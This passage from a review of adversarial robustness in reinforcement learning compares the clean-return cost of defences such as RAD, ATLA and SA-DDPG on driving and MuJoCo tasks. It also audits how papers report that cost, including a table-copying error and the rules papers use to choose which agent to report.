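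An agent can have no regret and still score badly, like the coin-flipping policy in the three-state example. Belaire and colleagues recognise that minimising regret can lower clean return, so they add a correction to RAD-DRN, the DQN-based version. In 500 final episodes without an adversary, the agent learns when to take the ordinary DQN's action and when to take the least-regret action.

RAD-PPO applies the same idea to PPO, and RAD-CHT trains the agent against a series of increasingly capable adversaries. The table gives clean returns and penalties, which are measured against undefended PPO for RAD-PPO and against undefended DQN for the other defences.

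| Agent | Highway | Merge | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended DQN | 24.91 | 14.83 | 9.55 | 9.90 |
| Undefended PPO | 22.80 | 11.08 | 10.33 | 9.26 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 28.55 (−14.6%) | 14.86 (−0.2%) | 10.29 (−7.7%) | 10.00 (−1.0%) |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.49 (13.7%) | 14.91 (−0.5%) | 6.75 (29.3%) | 10.00 (−1.0%) |
| RAD-DRN | 24.85 (0.2%) | 14.86 (−0.2%) | 10.39 (−8.8%) | 10.00 (−1.0%) |
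| RAD-CHT | 21.83 (12.4%) | 14.70 (0.9%) | 9.79 (−2.5%) | 4.52 (54.3%) |
| RAD-PPO | 21.01 (7.9%) | 13.91 (−25.5%) | 9.22 (10.7%) | 9.85 (−6.4%) |

RAD-DRN matched or beat DQN's clean return on every task except the highway, where its loss was negligible, although Belaire and colleagues write that the RAD methods have lower clean returns than ordinary agents. RAD-DRN was also far more robust to a learned adversary, scoring 22.65 on the highway and 10.0 at the intersection, compared with 3.68 and 1.31 for DQN.

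RAD-CHT's result at the intersection shows the weakness of minimising regret. It scored 4.52 without an attack and 4.50 and 4.67 under two kinds of attack. The attacks hardly reduced its return, but it earned less than half of DQN's clean return.

Some of the other differences depend on noisy or weak baselines. DQN's return on the highway task had a standard deviation of 20.27 over 50 random seeds, which gives a standard error of nearly 3 points, so RADIAL's gain and WocaR's loss there could both be due to chance. RAD-PPO's 25.5% gain on the merge task is measured against a poor PPO baseline, and it would be a 6.2% penalty if measured against DQN.

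The same tables include an older defence, from 2020, that is also called CARRL but is unrelated to the method of Wei and colleagues. It maximises the agent's minimum reward. Its clean return was 15.0% lower than DQN's on the merge task, 19.2% lower at the intersection and 2.0% lower on the highway, but 2.1% higher at the roundabout.

### Other vehicles as adversaries

In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021), the adversary is another car. The study used three cars at a T-junction in CARLA, a driving simulator that supplies camera images. Two cars trained with PPO first learned to cross the junction without an adversary. The third car then learned to make them fail, and the first two trained again with it present.

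Sharif and Marijan tested the original cars with and without the adversary, but tested the retrained cars only with it. They conclude that retraining improved driving. This is true under attack, but their results don't show whether retraining raised or lowered performance without the adversary.

The evidence is weak and points in both directions. The table gives error rates from tests with the more effective of two adversaries. That adversary learned to drive off the road instead of seeking collisions.

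| Measure | Car | Original, no adversary | Original, with adversary | Retrained, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-road driving | First | 9.3% | 90.7% | 3.6% |
| Off-road driving | Second | 28.3% | 97.5% | 16.9% |
| Collisions with cars | First | 0% | 54.8% | 8.3% |
| Collisions with cars | Second | 0% | 40.5% | 7.0% |

The retrained cars left the road less often under attack than the original cars did without an attack, so their steering in clean tests may well have improved. But this could be because retraining gave them 45% more practice, which the original cars evidently needed, since they still often drove off the road. The original cars never hit another car in clean tests. The retrained cars did have collisions under attack, and there is no way to tell whether they would also have them without the adversary.

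An adversarial vehicle can easily make a crash unavoidable, for example by cutting in too late for any manoeuvre to help. This is the traffic version of the narrow-bridge problem, and *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that it can make an agent drive very conservatively.

The paper's method, AlignADV, tests candidate scenarios with a rule-based driver that knows where the other vehicles will go. It then trains the scenario generator to favour those this driver can complete without a collision. The agent trains on a mixture of these scenarios and ordinary traffic, with more of whichever it is likely to fail. This could protect clean performance, because an agent that got worse at ordinary traffic would train on it more often. However, the rule-based driver can avoid collisions that would be unavoidable for a driver without its advance knowledge.

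### Driving networks trained by imitation

The most pessimistic results come from two robot-learning studies whose networks did not learn by reinforcement. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, trained a person-following robot from demonstrations. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, included a driving task in which a network learned to predict road curvature from camera images recorded while a human drove. This is supervised learning, which reduces the network's errors on recorded examples and involves no reward, so these studies measure a loss of accuracy or driving ability rather than a loss of unperturbed return.

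The 2021 robot used one network to recognise gestures that switched it on and off. When the researchers trained the network with pixel changes of 0, 1 and 2 levels out of 255, its clean accuracy was 98.4%, 92.8% and 71.9% respectively. The first drop in accuracy had no visible effect on the robot's behaviour, as 2 misread gestures affected it over seven test scenarios in both cases. The second drop made its behaviour much worse, raising that number to 18.

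A second network steered the robot using laser distance readings. Three versions of it were trained never to drive forward when an object was directly ahead, each with a stricter definition of an obstacle. The ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, while the restricted versions completed five, four and none as the definition tightened. However, the ordinary network could still be tricked into driving at an obstacle 10 cm away.

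In the 2022 driving task, the researchers trained several kinds of network with budgets from 0 to 8 levels per pixel, then counted how often each left the road in 400 simulated drives. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 drives in summer and winter conditions, which were like those in the training data. No network trained at the larger budgets could drive safely. In autumn and at night, which the training data didn't include, adversarial training made driving worse for every kind of network.

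These losses may overstate what a reinforcement learning agent would lose. An imitation network is never trained on the results of its own mistakes, so it doesn't learn to recover from them. This network also predicted only the road's curvature, so it couldn't slow down to compensate for less precise steering. CARRL's car could slow down, and it drove more slowly instead of failing more often.

The abstract of the 2022 paper also claims that the loss in nominal accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The introduction instead compares the loss with the improvement from newer techniques, such as larger networks and better training procedures. The paper's gesture-recognition results contradict the abstract's claim if both effects are measured in percentage points. Training one standard network at a budget of 4 levels lowered its clean accuracy from 93.5% to 68.6%,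 a loss of 25 points, and raised its accuracy under attack from 2.3% to 77.0%, a gain of 75 points.

The introduction's claim is closer to the evidence, though still too strong for some of it. In a repeat of the laser-guided task, larger networks recovered only a few points of accuracy, while the safety training removed about ten. The largest gesture network, trained at 8 levels with the newest procedure, reached 88.9% clean accuracy and 89.7% under attack. Its clean accuracy was 3 points above that of the same network with ordinary training but 5 points below that of the best ordinary network, so here too, robust training shows a gain or a loss depending on the baseline.

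## How often papers report the penalty, and what they leave out

A paper can test a defence thoroughly without showing how much clean return it loses. Readers can calculate this penalty from the clean returns of the defended and undefended agents, but they need several more numbers to judge whether it is meaningful.

Published counts of how often papers report these numbers are hard to find, if any exist. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) lists a common framework, a taxonomy of attacks and a review of attacks and training methods as its contributions, but no count of what each paper reports. The papers discussed in earlier sections are enough for a rough count.

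### A count of 21 papers

The sample is the 21 papers whose own tests of robustly trained reinforcement learning agents appear in those sections:

- **Altered observations (9):** the 2020 and 2021 papers by Zhang's group, and the papers on RADIAL, WocaR, CAR-DQN, S-DQN, VALT, BCL and reward-preserving attacks.
- **Altered actions or dynamics (7):** the papers on RARL, PR-MDP, OA-TD3, ROLAH and CoDRA, the Lunar Lander study and the small-robot study.
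- **Driving (5):** the papers on RAD, IGCARL and the 2026 CARRL, the lane-keeping study by Ma and colleagues, and the three-car study by Sharif and Marijan.

The sample leaves out papers cited only for an idea, papers whose results come from another group's account, and the imitation-learning studies, which involve no reward. Not every study reports return, so a "clean result" in the table can be a success rate, speed or cost.

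| What the paper gives | Papers |
|---|---|
| A clean result for the defended agent | 19 of 21 |
| A clean result for an undefended agent too | at least 18 of those 19 |
| Clean results as numbers, not only as graphs | at least 17 of 19 |
| A main baseline trained as long as the defended agent | at least 5 of 19 |
| Some measure of spread over training runs | at least 5 of 19 |
| Agents trained at more than one budget | at least 3 of 19 |

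The figures marked "at least" include only the papers whose practice the earlier sections establish. Some of the other papers may do the same, so the true figures may be higher.

The first row almost certainly overstates how often the field reports clean return. Most of these papers appear in earlier sections because they measure the penalty, so a paper that omitted clean return was less likely to be in the sample. The counts from these 21 papers therefore can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole literature.

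The top and bottom of the table show that papers in this sample usually report the two numbers needed to calculate a penalty, but less consistently report the information a reader needs to decide whether the defence caused it.

Papers differ in whether the defended agent and the baseline get the same amount of training. Training was equal in five papers: the 2020 paper by Zhang's group, the VALT, OA-TD3 and CoDRA papers, and the WocaR paper by Liang and colleagues, at least in its Atari tests. In at least five others, the defended agent got more training than the baseline on some tasks: the ATLA, RADIAL, CAR-DQN and BCL papers and the small-robot study. The RARL and ROLAH papers don't make clear whether training was equal.

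### Complete and partial omissions

The two papers that report no unperturbed result for the defended agents are the driving studies by Ma and colleagues and by Sharif and Marijan. Sharif and Marijan could have obtained this result by running one more set of test episodes.

Other papers report clean performance only in part. The reward-preserving paper shows clean return only in graphs, and the OA-TD3 paper leaves it out of its sweep over training budgets. The 2026 CARRL paper gives clean speeds and success rates but no return. Loss of speed may be more useful for a car, but readers cannot compare it with a loss of return on another task.

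Sometimes a paper reports the penalty in a table but doesn't discuss it in the text. In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues point out that their regulariser raised clean return on Humanoid with PPO, and on Ant and Walker2d with DDPG, but they don't mention that it lowered DDPG's clean return on Hopper by 5% to 7%. Their discussion of the Atari results covers only returns under attack, although the table shows that SA-DQN with PGD had a clean return of 34,032 on RoadRunner, 25.3% below the ordinary DQN's 45,534. A reader who skipped the tables would conclude that the regulariser is harmless or helpful in clean episodes.

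The abstract of the 2021 ATLA paper has the same problem, as Zhang and colleagues mention only performance under strong adversaries. In the body, they warn that regularisation can harm clean performance, but only in reference to their earlier method, SA-PPO. They don't discuss the most robust ATLA agent's own losses on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

These omissions are much less serious than a missing result, because readers can calculate the penalty by subtracting one table entry from another. They still matter when a reader chooses between methods based on abstracts, or when someone repeats the summary in a later paper without checking the tables.

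### A baseline that stopped early

In the appendix to the ATLA paper, Zhang and colleagues explain that longer training might slightly improve an undefended agent's clean return but makes no difference to its return under strong attacks. A baseline with less training can therefore be acceptable for comparing returns under strong attacks but misleading for measuring how much clean return a defense loses.

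That is a reasonable defence of the robustness comparison, but it is also an admission that the baseline for the clean-return penalty may be too low. If longer training had raised the undefended HalfCheetah agent's return by 3%, from 7117 to 7331, the ATLA agent's penalty would have been 16.0% instead of 13.5%.

The recurrent baseline also trained for only 2 million steps on HalfCheetah, against the ATLA agent's 5 million, and had a smaller hyperparameter search. The ATLA agent's 9.8% gain over it therefore comes from a comparison that matches the type of network but not the amount of training. After 2 million steps each, the ATLA agent's return was 5567 and the recurrent baseline's was 5609, a 0.7% loss for the ATLA agent.

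The early checkpoint slightly disadvantages the ATLA agent, because its training wasn't designed to end there. On Walker2d, the agent's gain over the recurrent baseline shrinks from 38% to 26% at that checkpoint, so extra training can't explain all of the gain.

The figure "5 million steps" is ambiguous because ATLA collects one batch of experience to update the agent and then another to update the adversary. If the total includes both, the agent learned from only 2.5 million steps, and the training was much closer to equal than it looks.

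### The repeated row in the 2020 paper

The apparent copying error in the 2020 paper's DDPG results covers a whole row of the main table. For agents attacked on half their training steps, the row repeats both the clean returns and the standard deviations of the undefended agents. The appendix has different values:

| Task | Undefended DDPG | Half of steps attacked, main table | Half of steps attacked, appendix |
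|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1487 ± 850 | 1487 ± 850 | 1522 ± 831 |
| Hopper | 3302 ± 762 | 3302 ± 762 | 2694 ± 497 |
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| Reacher | −4.37 ± 1.54 | −4.37 ± 1.54 | −5.20 ± 1.70 |
| Walker2d | 1870 ± 1418 | 1870 ± 1418 | 1818 ± 1187 |

Two separately trained agents could both score exactly 1000 on InvertedPendulum, where that is the maximum, but their returns would not match to the last digit on the other four tasks by chance. The main table's attacked returns agree with the appendix, so the table and the appendix describe the same agents, and only the table's clean returns seem to be wrong.

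The main table therefore hides the 18.4% penalty on Hopper and a loss of 0.83 points on Reacher.

The error also reverses a comparison between defences. SA-DDPG scored 3068 or 3128 on Hopper, depending on the solver. In the main table, it appears to lose more clean return there than the agent trained under attack, but it actually loses much less. An innocent mistake is by far the most likely explanation, because the error favoured the older defence that Zhang and colleagues were trying to improve on.

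The repeated row is in the version in the NeurIPS proceedings and was still in the July 2021 revision. The public code from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, *SA-DDPG*, includes trained agents, settings and clean returns for undefended DDPG and both versions of SA-DDPG, but not for the agents trained under attack. Another group would have to train new agents to check the figure of 2694, and those agents could easily score differently.

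There is a smaller discrepancy for SA-DDPG on Reacher. The main table gives the clean return of the version trained with SGLD as −5.38 ± 1.74, the appendix as −5 ± 1, and the code page as −5.00. The appendix figures match those in the main table with the decimals cut off, and the code page's figure may be the appendix's −5 with two zeros added. Relative to the absolute value of the baseline's −4.37, the loss is 23% using −5.38 and 14% using −5.00.

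Neither error changes the paper's main conclusions, but both are reasons to check a penalty copied from a results table against the appendix, especially if the penalty is exactly zero on a task where returns normally vary.

### How papers choose which agent to report

Repeated training runs of the same method produce agents of very different quality, so a paper that reports only one agent's results needs a rule for choosing that agent. For ATLA, Zhang and colleagues ranked their 21 agents by each agent's lowest return under any of four attacks and reported the median agent.

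An example shows how far that agent's clean return can be from typical. Suppose five training runs of a defence turn out like this:

| Run | Clean return | Attacked return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3600 | 500 |
| B | 3500 | 900 |
| C | 2800 | 1100 |
| D | 3400 | 1500 |
| E | 3300 | 1900 |

Run C has the median attacked return, so the paper would report that run's clean return of 2800, a penalty of 17.6% against the baseline of 3400. The median clean return of the five runs is also 3400, so by that measure there is no penalty. If run C's clean return had been 3900, the paper would have reported a gain of 14.7%.

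If clean and attacked return are unrelated, the reported clean return is that of a random run, so the penalty is noisy but not biased. If one steadily rises or falls as the other rises, the agent in the middle on one measure will be near the middle on the other, and the rule does little harm.

A consistent bias would require a more unusual pattern, such as some runs producing agents that barely move. These agents would have a poor clean return but little for an attack to take away, so they could rank near the middle for robustness. The published penalty would be too large if this happened among the defended agents, and too small if it happened among the undefended agents, because the baseline would be too low.

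Readers can't tell whether either happened with ATLA, because the paper doesn't give the clean returns of the other 20 agents. The 2020 paper does show the clean returns of all its PPO and DDPG agents in box plots, though not those of its Atari agents, so readers can estimate the typical clean return. But clean and attacked returns are in separate plots, so readers can't match the two results for the same agent. The caption for the PPO plots also describes each box as covering at least 15 agents and then refers to the percentiles of 30.

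Other selection rules have a more predictable effect. The RARL table compares the best run on each side, which is fair to both but gives little information about a typical run. BCL selects only the defended agents for clean return, and this tends to make the penalty look smaller.

One-sided selection can have a large effect. If clean return is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 500 points, the best of five runs will average about 580 points above the mean. On Hopper, where the single undefended baseline agent averages 3167, a defence with no effect on clean return would then appear to raise it by about 18%.

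Publishing every agent's clean return would add very little work. For each ATLA agent it reported, Zhang's group trained 100 to 200 adversaries to find the most damaging attack. Testing all 21 agents for 50 clean episodes of at most 1000 steps each would take about a million simulation steps, half as many as it took to train a single undefended Hopper agent.

### What a paper would have to report

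The first two items below are enough to calculate a penalty and attribute it to the defence with some confidence. The others are needed to compare it with a penalty from another paper.

- **Clean returns in numbers.** The paper should give them for the defended and undefended agents on every task, with the number of test episodes. On tasks where zero isn't a natural minimum, such as Pong, it should also give the score range or a random agent's score.
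- **A matched baseline.** The undefended agent should have the same algorithm, the same network, as many training steps and a comparable search for good settings. Steps that only train the adversary should be listed separately. If a better ordinary agent is available, its clean return belongs in the table too.
- **The strength of the training.** This means the training budget with its norm and scale, the share of steps attacked and the weight of any regulariser. The ATLA paper's settings table, for example, has no regulariser weight for SA-PPO on Walker2d. Showing how the penalty depends on the budget requires clean returns from at least two training budgets, with everything else unchanged.
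- **Results for every training run.** Each run's clean return should appear beside its attacked return, along with the rule for choosing any agent that the paper singles out. For the seven methods and four tasks in the ATLA paper's main comparison, this would be a file with 588 rows.
- **The exact version of the task.** The SA-DDPG code page specifies MuJoCo 1.5 and tasks such as Ant-v2. Without this information, a difference between two groups' baselines could come from the simulator instead of the training.
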